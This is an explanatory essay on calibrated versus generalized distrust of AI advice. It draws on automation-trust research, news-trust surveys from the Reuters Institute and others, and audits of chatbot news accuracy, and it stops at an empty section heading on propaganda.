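# Generalized Skepticism and Calibrated Trust in AI Advice: How to Measure the Difference

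## What it means for trust to match reliability

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the reliability of its source. The idea comes from research on automation, where psychologists and engineers wanted to know why pilots and plant operators relied too much on some automatic systems and refused to use others. It now applies to anyone who reads an answer from an AI chatbot, because chatbots can give wrong answers in the same fluent and confident prose as right ones. Many people say they distrust these answers. Many also doubt the news whether an editor or an algorithm chose it, an attitude that Fletcher and Nielsen named in *Generalised Scepticism*.

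Suppose two people, Ruth and Colin, both tell a pollster they distrust chatbots. Ruth uses one most days, accepting its good answers and rejecting the bad ones, while Colin rejects every answer. The pollster records the same reply for both, although Ruth finds the chatbot quite useful and Colin gets no use from it. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which answers were right and which ones each person accepted.

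### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behavior of acting on a source's advice, whatever one feels about the source. The review places trust and reliance at different points in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a source shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it, so an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

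People also rely on what they say they distrust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, points out that people tell pollsters they have no trust in the police and then call them when trouble threatens. O'Neill treats this conduct as better evidence than the poll answer. Similarly, people who really fear tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, so the fact that most people drink it is some evidence that they trust it. But when people can't opt out, their conduct is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. By the same reasoning, heavy use of a chatbot that an employer has built into the office software is very weak evidence of what the staff think of it.

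A source's reliability is how often it is right on a stated set of questions at a stated time. A chatbot might get 95 out of 100 questions about capital cities right and 60 out of 100 about the parking rules of a small town, and both figures might change with next month's version. We therefore have to specify the questions and the date before we can check whether trust matches reliability.

Trust can also match reliability by luck. Suppose a man trusts a chatbot to be right 80% of the time because he likes the company that makes it, and the chatbot happens to be right 80% of the time. His trust is calibrated but not warranted, because warranted trust is based on the source's reliability and would fall if the source got worse. The only way to test for warranted trust is to find or create a difference in reliability and see whether trust changes with it.

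### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See graph a person's trust in a system against the system's capability, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points above the line represent overtrust, which can lead people to use a system where it fails, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead them to reject a system that would have helped. Calibration is how close a person's trust is to that line.

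Resolution, a separate property, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. One simple way to measure it is to divide the change in trust by the change in reliability. If a source improves from 50% right to 90% right and a person's trust rises from 60% to 64%, the ratio is 4 points divided by 40, or 0.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that trust changes as much as reliability does.

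Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration. Someone whose trust is always 20 points below a source's actual reliability has a ratio of 1 but is wrong every time. Conversely, someone who always gives 70% trust to a source whose reliability varies between 50% and 90% may be correct on average without noticing any of the variation. The second case is a bigger problem for researchers because comparing average trust with average reliability would show no error.

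Lee and See add specificity, which comes in two kinds. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system instead of to the whole. Someone whose trust is functionally specific might trust a chatbot to translate a letter but not to supply legal citations. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust adjusts as the moment or situation changes, for instance when a user's questions to the same chatbot move from settled history to last night's election.

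People seem to differ in how well they match their trust to a system's reliability. In several of the automation studies that Lee and See review, some participants' trust changed substantially as the system's capability changed, while other participants' trust barely moved. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. In research on trust between people, those more inclined to trust others were also better at predicting others' trustworthiness. This evidence is thin, and the experimental result comes from a single condition, but it is enough to make it unsafe to treat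 low trust as a sign of good judgment.

### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill argues that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Public discussion tends to treat low trust as a problem and more trust as the cure, but O'Neill calls more trust a stupid aim.

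Pollsters ask whether people trust types, such as doctors, journalists or bankers, and a question about a type demands one uniform reply. O'Neill's lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, contrasts these general attitudes with judgments about particular cases. A judgment about one bank manager draws on evidence about that manager and can be a bad judgment if it ignores that evidence, whereas an attitude toward bank managers in general need not rest on any evidence. The number of people who trust something also doesn't show whether it deserves trust. O'Neill points out that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, despite an advertiser's claim that they can't. We therefore have to judge trustworthiness directly, by asking whether this person or institution is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

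Trusting too much and trusting too little can both do harm. O'Neill's examples are the investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles. Lee and See give examples from automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. With language models, the systems behind chatbots, excessive trust is easier to see. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six citations to cases that a model had invented. Nobody files an incident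 report when a person rejects correct advice, so blanket doubt looks safer than it is. How the two harms compare depends on the case, since a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong film recommendation.

A count of right answers does not fully capture O'Neill's argument, because honesty depends on motive, which reliability as defined here leaves out. Lee and See account for motive by listing three bases of trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. Someone who doubts a chatbot because its maker profits from steering users toward certain products may have a good reason that no score on a set of factual questions can address. Low trust in an accurate source therefore does not match the source's accuracy, but it is not necessarily a mistake. When someone is only deciding whether to believe a factual answer, however,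 what they stand to gain or lose depends mostly on whether the answer is accurate.

### Skepticism and cynicism

Research on news has terms for the difference between Ruth and Colin. *Constructive Skepticism, Dysfunctional Cynicism?* (Quiring, Ziegele and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes skepticism toward the media from cynicism. Skeptics criticize flaws they have observed, such as a habit of exaggerating bad news, and tolerate them as long as they remain exceptions. Cynics reject the media as a whole and blame its faults on bad motives, such as a plan to manipulate the public. In a representative German survey, skepticism was associated with higher general trust in the media and cynicism with lower trust.

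That result shows that two people can both be critical while one has high trust and the other has low trust. It is weaker evidence about which attitude causes which, because it comes from survey associations. The positive link between skepticism and trust is also partly due to how skepticism is defined, since an attitude that includes tolerance of flaws is likely to be compatible with trust.

Tsfati and Barnoy (2025), in *Media Cynicism, Media Skepticism and Automatic Media Trust*, object to treating cynicism and skepticism as separate attitudes, because a person could then score high on both, which seems illogical. They prefer a single scale from automatic rejection to automatic trust, with deliberate skeptics in between. On this view, cynics and uncritical believers both respond automatically. The data give this some support, since both groups judged the media in general on partisan grounds,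 while skeptics' evaluations were independent of their politics. Tsfati and Barnoy also propose testing whether a skeptic's trust varies more from story to story than a cynic's.

Cynicism doesn't seem to protect people from falsehood. According to the University of Kansas's *Study finds people more cynical toward news more likely to believe misinformation*, people who knew more about news were more skeptical and less cynical, and more cynical people were more likely to believe false claims.

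For measuring trust in AI advice, the useful part of the distinction between cynicism and skepticism is whether doubt responds to evidence of reliability. Cynicism here means doubt that does not respond to such evidence, whatever the doubter thinks of anyone's motives. Generalized skepticism means low trust in all sources at once. The two often occur together, but they don't have to. If Colin doubts every source but changes his mind when somebody shows him a good record, he is not a cynic. His uniform doubt is also correct if every source available to him is poor.

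### The source, the topic and the single answer

O'Neill suggests that the sensible response to being asked whether you trust elementary school teachers is "To do what?" She might trust a certain teacher to teach the reception class to read but not to drive the school minibus. A pollster who asks only whether people trust teachers gets an answer averaged over tasks that respondents would judge separately in daily life.

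Trust in a chatbot has the same layers: how far a person trusts the chatbot as a whole, how far they trust it on a topic such as medicine or cookery, and whether they believe a particular answer. Lee and See report no dependable link between people's general trust and their trust in specific others, so we can't assume that a finding at one level holds at the next. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time about cookery and 60% about tax, and a user asks about both equally often. Trust of 75% across the board matches the chatbot's overall reliability, but it is too low for cookery and too high for tax.

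Trust can also match a source's overall reliability without matching the reliability of its individual answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user who believes it is right 80% of the time, and so accepts 80 answers at random, looks perfectly calibrated. On average, this user accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones, making 32 mistakes. A user who accepted everything would make only 20. Knowing how reliable a source is helps a person decide whether to consult it, but not which answers to reject. Conversely, a user might spot all 20 errors and still guess that the chatbot is right only half the time, because errors are easier to remember.

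Researchers who study decisions made with AI have moved away from using trust ratings to measure good use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 papers, adopts a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A rating of the system as a whole doesn't measure whether people do this.

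### Three people with the same average

In this example, which uses invented figures, Ruth, Colin and a third person, Petra, estimate how likely an answer from each of four sources is to be right. Petra has learned to trust the wrong sources.

| Source | Right answers per 100 | Ruth's trust | Colin's trust | Petra's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 48% | 30% | 12% |
| B | 70 | 36% | 30% | 24% |
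| C | 50 | 24% | 30% | 36% |
| D | 30 | 12% | 30% | 48% |
| Average | 60 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

All three have an average trust of 30%, so a pollster who published only the average would describe them as equally distrustful. Comparing that average with the average reliability of the sources doesn't distinguish them either, because all three are 30 points below it.

Measuring how much trust varies distinguishes Colin, whose trust is flat, from Ruth and Petra, but it can't distinguish Ruth from Petra, because their figures are the same four numbers in opposite order. Distinguishing them requires comparing each figure with the reliability of its source. For every 20 points of reliability, Ruth's trust rises by 12 and Petra's falls by 12, which gives them resolutions of 0.6 and minus 0.6, with Colin at zero.

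Ruth is not well calibrated, since she underrates every source on the list, but her ranking still helps her choose a good source. If each person takes 100 questions to the source they trust most, Ruth gets about 90 right answers and Petra gets about 30. Colin has no favorite, so he picks at random and gets about 60.

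## What surveys show about trust in editors, algorithms and chatbots

Most evidence about public trust in the news and in chatbots comes from surveys that ask people for an overall opinion of a source. The finding that gave generalized skepticism its name also came from such surveys. *Generalised Scepticism*, a 2018 study by the media researchers Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined how people deal with news on social media, where journalists produce the stories and algorithms decide who sees them. It combined focus groups with online surveys in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

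Fletcher and Nielsen found that people who were skeptical of how editors select news also tended to be skeptical of how algorithms select it, according to *How do people feel about news selected by algorithms on social media?* from the Reuters Institute, a center for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford. This contradicted a common assumption at the time that people who disliked journalists' choices would trust algorithms instead. Most people did not understand exactly how the algorithms worked, but they did not accept the results uncritically. Younger people approved of algorithms more than older people did.

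*Editors vs algorithms* (Goodman, 2016) describes focus groups that the institute ran in the same four countries with younger (20 to 34) and older (35 to 54) people. Most had never thought much about who or what chose their news. Those who preferred algorithms said algorithms have no political agenda and draw on many outlets. Those who preferred editors, mainly older people, valued their expertise, and some liked being able to write to an editor and complain. Older Germans in particular worried about what would happen to their personal data. Participants could therefore give different reasons for doubting each kind of selection.

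### The survey question and its 2023 repeat

The survey question began with a short explanation that every news website, app and social network decides what to show its users, and that either editors or algorithms can make the decision. Respondents then rated three statements, printed in full in *My friends, editors, algorithms, and I* (Thurman, Moeller and colleagues, 2019), on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." Each described one way of choosing stories as "a good way to get news": selection by editors and journalists, automatic selection based on what the respondent had read before, and automatic selection based on what the respondent's friends had read.

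The institute put these statements to people in 26 countries in 2016, as part of its annual *Digital News Report*, and again in the same countries in 2023. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement, first in the four countries Fletcher and Nielsen studied and then on average across all 26 countries in 2023.

| | Editors and journalists | Own past reading | Friends' past reading |
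|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2016 | 36% | 36% | 23% |
| Spain, 2016 | 32% | 40% | 23% |
| United States, 2016 | 22% | 37% | 17% |
| United Kingdom, 2016 | 20% | 31% | 13% |
| Average of all the countries, 2023 | 27% | 30% | 19% |

The 2016 figures, from the Reuters Institute's *People Want Personalised Recommendations (Even as They Worry about the Consequences)*, support two readings, as the title suggests. In almost every country, more people approved of selection based on their own past reading than of selection by editors, which suggests a preference for algorithms. But fewer than a third of people in the UK approved of even the more popular method, which suggests general skepticism.

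The case for calling this skepticism "generalized" rests on the correlation between people's answers, which was about 0.5 for each pair in the Reuters Institute's *Attitudes towards algorithms and their impact on news* (2023). A correlation of 0 would mean that a person's opinion of editors didn't help predict their opinion of algorithms, and 1 would mean that it predicted it perfectly. Few people approved of editors while disapproving of algorithms that follow their own past reading. Even people who got their news mainly through platforms were only 7 or 8 percentage points more likely to approve of each kind of algorithm than those who went directly to news sites.

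Opinion changed little in seven years. Approval of selecting news by a person's own past reading fell by 6 points and approval of the other two methods fell by 3 points each, but disapproval did not rise. The people who stopped agreeing seem to have moved to "neither agree nor disagree", which grew by 4 to 6 points. In 2023, 30% agreed that selection by their own past reading was a good way to get news, about 30% disagreed, and some 40% did neither. Some of that last group may be skeptics, but others may just have no opinion, so it is a stretch to count them all as skeptics.

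### Trust in chatbots

In its more recent surveys, the Reuters Institute asked about chatbots and used the word "trust." In the 2026 *Digital News Report*, 37% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, and 20% said they trusted news from AI chatbots. The institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. About 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, so the overall figure mostly reflects the views of non-users (10% of 44 plus 90% of 17 is about 20).

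The gap has two simple explanations. People who already trust chatbots may be more likely to start using them (selection), or people who start using them may find that the answers are good and come to trust them (learning). Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 trust chatbots and 800 don't, and suppose that nobody ever changes their mind. If 22% of the trusting group and 7% of the others start using chatbots, there will be 100 users, 44 of whom trust them. Of the 900 non-users, 156 will trust them, or about 17%. Selection alone can therefore produce almost exactly the survey's figures.

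Suppose instead that 17% of people trust chatbots and that 100 people start using them for reasons unrelated to trust. Seventeen of them already trust chatbots. If good experiences lead another 27 to trust them, we again get 44% among users and 17% among non-users. Researchers cannot distinguish the two cases by surveying each person once. They would have to measure trust before and after people begin using a chatbot, or give access to a random selection of people. Even if trust rose with use, the answers might have seemed good but been wrong.

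In countries where people trust chatbots more, they also use them more, and this link is stronger than it is for social media. In the UK, only 4% use chatbots for news and 6% trust them, according to Press Gazette's *news publishing trends for 2026*. The Reuters Institute leans toward selection as the explanation, suggesting that people have to decide to ask a chatbot for news, whereas they come across news on social media while doing something else. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out learning, since people in countries with more use have also had more experience with chatbots.

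An earlier survey shows how much trust ratings depend on whether people have heard of a product. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US. On average, 29% trusted ChatGPT. In every country except Argentina, fewer people trusted ChatGPT than trusted the news. Trust in ChatGPT exceeded distrust by 12 points, so about 17% distrusted it and more than half of respondents neither trusted nor distrusted it.

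Twelve percent of people trusted Microsoft's Copilot, and the same share trusted Meta AI. Trust exceeded distrust by 5 points for Copilot but fell short of it by 4 points for Meta AI, so about 7% distrusted Copilot and about 16% distrusted Meta AI. Reporting only the 12% would hide that more than twice as many people distrusted Meta AI as Copilot. It would also make Copilot look widely doubted, when about four-fifths of people had expressed no view on it, many because they had never heard of it.

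In the same survey, 50% of people who had seen an AI-written answer above their search results in the past week said they trusted such answers. This figure is not directly comparable with the 29% for ChatGPT, which includes people who had never come across the product. Still, the 50% figure suggests that people who see AI answers don't generally reject them.

Trust looks lower in American data. In *Where Americans get and trust political information* (Shin, 2026), a report from the Weidenbaum Center at Washington University in St. Louis, 2,954 people said how often they trusted political information from three kinds of source. Thirty-seven percent trusted traditional media "most of the time" or "just about always," compared with 20% for social media and 12% for AI chatbots. More than half said they almost never trusted chatbots, compared with 21% for traditional media. The question was about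 politics, where people have more reason to suspect bias than with recipes or spelling, and trusting a source most of the time is a higher bar than trusting it at all.

Depending on the question and on who answers it, then, the share of people who trust AI ranges from 12% to 50%.

| What people rated | Who answered | Share who trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Political information from chatbots | Americans, October 2025 | 12% |
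| News from chatbots | Non-users, 2026 | 17% |
| News from chatbots | Everyone, 2026 | 20% |
| ChatGPT | Everyone in six countries, 2025 | 29% |
| News from chatbots | Users, 2026 | 44% |
| AI answers in search results | People who had seen one that week, 2025 | 50% |

None of these figures is a correlation, so they don't show whether the people who doubt chatbots also doubt the news. Shin's breakdown by political party suggests that the two groups are at least partly different. More than half of Democrats trusted traditional media, compared with roughly a quarter of Republicans, but about one in ten of each group trusted chatbots. If a single attitude explained all the answers, we would expect the party with less trust in the media to have less trust in chatbots too. This is weak evidence, because when trust is as low as 12% there isn't much room for a gap between the parties.

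### What a correlation of 0.5 means

Low approval of several sources does not by itself show that doubt is general, because different people might doubt different sources. In a group of 200 people, 60 might approve of editors and 60 of algorithms. About 18 people would approve of both if the two opinions were unrelated, and 60 would if the opinions always went together. With a correlation of 0.5, 39 would approve of both, 21 only of editors, 21 only of algorithms and 119 of neither.

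The link in this example is strong, since 65% of the people who approve of editors also approve of algorithms, compared with 15% of everyone else. But of the 81 people who approve of at least one method, more than half (42) approve of only one. The real surveys correlated answers on a five-point scale, so the exact numbers would be different, but many people can still approve of one method and not the other when the correlation is 0.5.

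Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that the other answer predicts, which here is 25%. Someone who used people's opinions of editors to guess their opinions of algorithms would have a typical error only about 13% smaller than if they had guessed the average for everyone.

If one general attitude influences both answers, it could account for half of the variation in each, rather than the quarter obtained by squaring their correlation of 0.5. Each answer is an imperfect sign of the attitude, and the correlation between the answers is the product of their separate correlations with it. Two answers that each have a correlation of 0.71 with the attitude will therefore have a correlation of about 0.5 with each other. The attitude's share of the variation in each answer is 0.71 squared, or about half.

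People also don't answer a survey question the same way every time, and this randomness weakens the correlations between answers. Suppose people's answers to each question had a correlation of 0.7 with their answers to the same question a month later. Dividing 0.5 by 0.7 gives an estimated correlation of 0.71 between their settled opinions of the two sources, and a single general attitude could then account for about 71% of the variation in those opinions. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore compatible with a moderate or quite a strong general attitude, depending on the assumptions.

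### Where the shared part could come from

Thurman and colleagues analyzed survey answers that 53,314 people gave in 2016. They speculate that people who are less trusting in general are less willing to let anyone or anything choose their news. This explanation is the closest to the usual idea of generalized skepticism.

The correlation could also be partly an artifact of the questionnaire. Respondents answered the three statements together, and someone in a hurry may tick the same box three times. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Thurman and colleagues cite evidence, which they call weak, that answers correlate more strongly when the questions are on the same screen than when they are on separate screens.

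In 2023, people who were very or extremely interested in news were more likely to approve of all three methods of selecting it. The pattern was even clearer for trust in news. Among those who strongly agreed that they could trust most news, 55% approved of selection by editors and 52% approved of selection based on their own past reading. People who enjoy the news may well be happier with every way of getting it, which would tell us little about skepticism.

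However, differences of this kind probably can't explain most of the correlation. Thurman and colleagues used 13 characteristics to predict people's answers, including age, interest in news, trust in news and worries about privacy. Judging by the variation their models left unexplained, together these accounted for only about an eighth of the differences between people's answers. Characteristics that explain an eighth of the variation in each of two answers can produce a correlation of at most about 0.13 between them. If the 2016 answers were as strongly correlated as the 2023 ones, most of the correlation must have come from something else.

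The last possibility is that the doubters are right. If editors, algorithms and chatbots all do a mediocre job, people who have noticed this will rate all three low. This would create a correlation only if other people hadn't noticed, because if everyone gave the same low ratings, the averages would be low but there would be no differences between people to correlate.

### Separating general trust from trust in particular sources

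A statistical model can separate some of these explanations. It treats each answer as a sum of four parts:

answer = average for the source + (loading × general trust) + trust specific to the source + noise

General trust is a single score for each person that affects their answers about every source. A source's loading measures how strongly general trust affects answers about that source. Specific trust is how much more or less someone trusts a source than their general trust predicts. A person with low general trust may still have high specific trust in one newspaper.

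The three questions about news selection are too few to test this model. They produce three correlations, and the model has three adjustable loadings, so it will fit almost any set of answers. With only one question about each source, researchers also can't separate trust specific to that source from noise.

Asking at least two questions about each source solves both problems. Suppose researchers ask how often editors, algorithms and chatbots give people accurate information, and how often they leave out something important. The researchers score the second answer in reverse, so that a high number always means a good opinion. Suppose two answers about the same source have a correlation of 0.7, and two answers about different sources have a correlation of 0.35. Answers about different sources share only general trust, so if general trust affects every answer equally, it accounts for 35% of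 the variation. Answers about the same source also share specific trust, which accounts for another 35% (0.7 minus 0.35). The remaining 30% comes from noise and effects specific to each question.

The correlations of 0.5 in the *Digital News Report* are not enough to establish where the public falls between entirely general and entirely specific trust. If trust were entirely general, answers about different sources would be as closely correlated as two answers about the same source, and if it were entirely specific, they would be uncorrelated.

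The model doesn't show what the general part consists of, but better questionnaires can help. Reversing one question in each pair helps because someone who gives every source the same high number will then contradict themselves. Researchers can also put the questions on different screens, or ask them in different weeks, and see whether the correlations fall. They can ask whether people trust strangers or doctors, to learn whether the general attitude extends beyond the news, and they can compare people with the same level of interest in news.

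An attitude questionnaire cannot show that the doubters are right, because that depends on how good the sources are. In the earlier example, the model would reveal Colin's uniform trust, but not whether Ruth or Petra trusts the right sources.

### Approval, trust and accuracy

The question also does not mention accuracy, so it is unclear what people mean when they say that something is not "a good way to get news." An algorithm that showed a football fan only accurate football reports would be a bad way to learn about an election. People can believe every story an algorithm shows them and still worry about what it leaves out. In 2023, 48% of people worried that more personalized news might make them miss important information, and 46% worried about missing challenging viewpoints.

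The question about editors has the same problem, since a reader may think a newspaper gets its facts right and still find its choice of stories dull or slanted. Thurman and colleagues cite research that defines trust in the news media as trust in what journalists select, separate from objectivity or truth. By that definition, the survey does measure a kind of trust, but not one we can compare with a count of right and wrong answers.

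Asking about trust directly doesn't entirely solve this problem. When the Reuters Institute asked people in 2025 why they trusted AI answers in search results, many praised the speed and convenience. "Because it's fast and saves me time," one person said, adding that the answer was usually close to what they were looking for. Others said they trusted AI because it draws on so much data, and many said they would check answers about health or politics. These people may all have chosen the same survey response, though only some were thinking about accuracy.

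A few surveys do ask about accuracy. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Even a fairly reliable chatbot could produce this result. Someone who reads 200 answers from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time will see about 10 wrong ones, and could truthfully report seeing errors sometimes. The figure also counts only the errors that people noticed, or thought they noticed. To compare people's opinion of a chatbot with its record, researchers would have to ask them for a number, such as how many of its next 100 answers about the news will be right.

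### Caution or diffuse doubt

The Reuters Institute takes "some comfort" from the skepticism it found in 2023. The surveys suggest that people are more cautious than many of the worst fears about social media assume, which is that audiences are passive and believe whatever an algorithm shows them. On this interpretation, people doubt both editors and algorithms because neither is perfect. Nieman Lab's (2023) account of the results suggests that many people also think editors have agendas and biases.

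The opposing reading is that people would doubt any source a pollster mentioned. Most people in Fletcher and Nielsen's study did not know exactly how algorithms filter the news, and most members of the 2016 focus groups had hardly thought about the subject, so it is hard to see how they could have assessed it carefully. But someone who has seen years of bad recommendations has a reason to doubt them, even without knowing or having thought about how they were produced.

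The best evidence on this question comes from the details of Thurman and colleagues' analysis. Some worries ought to affect one source more than another, and in this survey they did. People who doubted that the news media were free of political influence approved less of selection by editors, but hardly less of selection based on their own past reading. The coefficients, which measure the strength of each link with other characteristics held constant, were 0.08 and 0.01. Worry about missing important information had its strongest link with selection based on friends' reading, which is arguably the method most likely to leave important stories out.

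Other results look more like generalized skepticism. People who worried about what personalized news meant for their privacy approved less of algorithms that select stories based on what they have read (a coefficient of −0.09), as one would expect. But they also approved less of editors (−0.06), who can choose a front page without knowing anything about the reader. People who doubted that the media were free of commercial influence approved less of all three methods, by about the same amount. That might be reasonable, since advertising pays for both newspapers and social networks, or it might also be generalized skepticism.

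Both readings may be right about different people. The Reuters Institute's *Snap judgements* looks at people who generally distrust news, particularly those with little interest in politics or journalism, whose doubt is unlikely to come from studying the coverage closely. Sora Park and colleagues' *Exploring responses to mainstream news among heavy and non news users* found "pragmatic scepticism," "selective trust" and "generalised cynicism" even among people who follow the news closely, and all three tended to lead to some checking. Among people who don't follow the news, mistrust could lead to little effort and further disengagement. People in either group might tell a pollster that editors and algorithms are both bad ways to get news.

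## How reliable AI answers are, and why the figures are hard to set against survey trust

Researchers assess the quality of chatbots' answers through audits, in which they ask several chatbots a set of questions and have someone grade the replies. The result depends on the questions, the graders, the definition of a fault and the version of each chatbot tested. An audit can therefore help show whether people trust chatbots too little or too much, but only for the kinds of answers it covered.

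### What counts as a fault

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC, is one of the largest audits of how chatbots answer questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organizers did not choose them to trip up the chatbots. Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to just over 3,000 answers, but the published percentages cover only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

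The graders, 271 journalists from the broadcasters, did not know which chatbot had written each answer. They rated each answer on its accuracy, its sourcing, the context it gave, whether it separated fact from opinion, and whether it added a slant that its source lacked. For each criterion, they chose between no issues, some issues and significant issues. A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead a reader.

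The audit's headline was that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, but the same grades support several other headlines. The second and last rows of the table below come from adding up the counts in the audit's appendix.

| What counts as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, however small, on any criterion | 81% |
| Any factual inaccuracy, however small, leaving aside quotations | 48% |
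| A significant issue on any criterion | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A significant inaccuracy, including in quotations | 20% |
| A significant inaccuracy, leaving aside quotations | 17% |

Four out of five answers had something wrong with them, but four out of five also had no serious inaccuracy. The inaccuracy figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, and the sourcing figure is more relevant to someone who wants to check it. An answer can be entirely correct and still link to an unrelated page.

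The choice of criterion also changes which chatbot looks worst. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other chatbot, and most of these were sourcing problems. It accounted for 483 of the 848 serious sourcing problems in the audit, and excluding it lowers the sourcing figure from 31% to 18%. But leaving aside quotations, Gemini had the lowest rate of serious inaccuracies, at 14% of answers, compared with 16% to 20% for the other three.

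The choice of questions affects the results as much as the rubric does. Leaving out sourcing, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The six hardest questions average 44% and the six easiest average 15%, so an audit using only the hardest six would have reported a figure about three times as high as one using only the easiest six, even with the same chatbots and graders. The audit covers 2,709 answers but only 30 questions, so it is less precise than the number of answers makes it look.

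The graders had professional standards, but they also had an interest in the result, since the broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the chatbots' names kept graders from favoring one over another, but they could still grade all of them harshly. Some errors were indisputable. Three of the chatbots named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and in one case the same answer gave the date he died. Other errors were subtler, as when the Spanish broadcaster RTVE faulted ChatGPT for writing that a French politician lacked "experience" when the source suggested that he lacked "preparation." Teams at each broadcaster then checked every significant issue that a journalist had flagged, which works better for removing false alarms than for finding errors the journalist missed.

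All of these figures describe systems that their makers have since replaced. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, which was no longer OpenAI's default model when the audit came out in October 2025. The BBC's own results suggest that the figures can change quickly. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in the six months between its first round and this one. Some of that fall may not be real improvement, because the organizers had to settle the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots. The change from paid versions of some chatbots in the first round to only free ones in the second may have had the opposite effect.

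### Later audits

More recent audits give both better and worse figures. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions, generated daily from that day's BBC reporting in six languages. The chatbots picked the right option 88% of the time, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 96%.

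Multiple-choice questions are easier because the right answer is among the options. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average. They also added a false detail to some of the English questions, as a user who misremembers something might. Four leading systems that had scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* gives an everyday example from a test by Which?, the British consumer group. When asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account, ChatGPT offered advice without pointing out that the allowance is £20,000.

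Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of 12,542 chatbot answers about politics, health, the economy and other subjects contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT did best, with errors in 9% of its answers, and Grok did worst, with errors in 43%. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the BBC-based test by Suzgun and colleagues, in which Grok 4 got 95% right and GPT-5 got 85%.

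The two audits used different versions of the chatbots, which may explain some of this. Access to the BBC may explain more, because a chatbot with access to BBC articles has an advantage on questions written from them. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%, probably because some AI companies respect the BBC's ban on automated copying and others don't.

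A third difference is that Suzgun and colleagues scored one detail per question, whereas Forum AI's audit counted a single error anywhere in a reply against the chatbot. Longer answers therefore do worse under the audit's method. One study of Google's AI summaries found that their cited sources did not support about 1 in 9 claims. If unsupported claims fall at random, each claim is equally reliable however long the summary is, but the chance of at least one unsupported claim rises from 11% in a summary with one claim to 69% in a summary with ten.

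Forum AI found that 90% of answers about the American midterm elections were flawed, but it counted political slant and poor sources as well as errors. About a third of answers on topics relevant to voting contained a factual error. AI systems graded the answers, after Forum AI had adjusted the systems until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. They disagreed with the experts in the other 14% of cases, which is more than ChatGPT's error rate.

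Other rubrics can hide factual errors by averaging accuracy with other qualities. In *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts scored chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 on factuality, balance, tone and one other quality, then averaged the four scores. A paragraph with 2 for factuality and 5 for everything else would still get 4.25 out of 5.

### Propaganda and repeated questions

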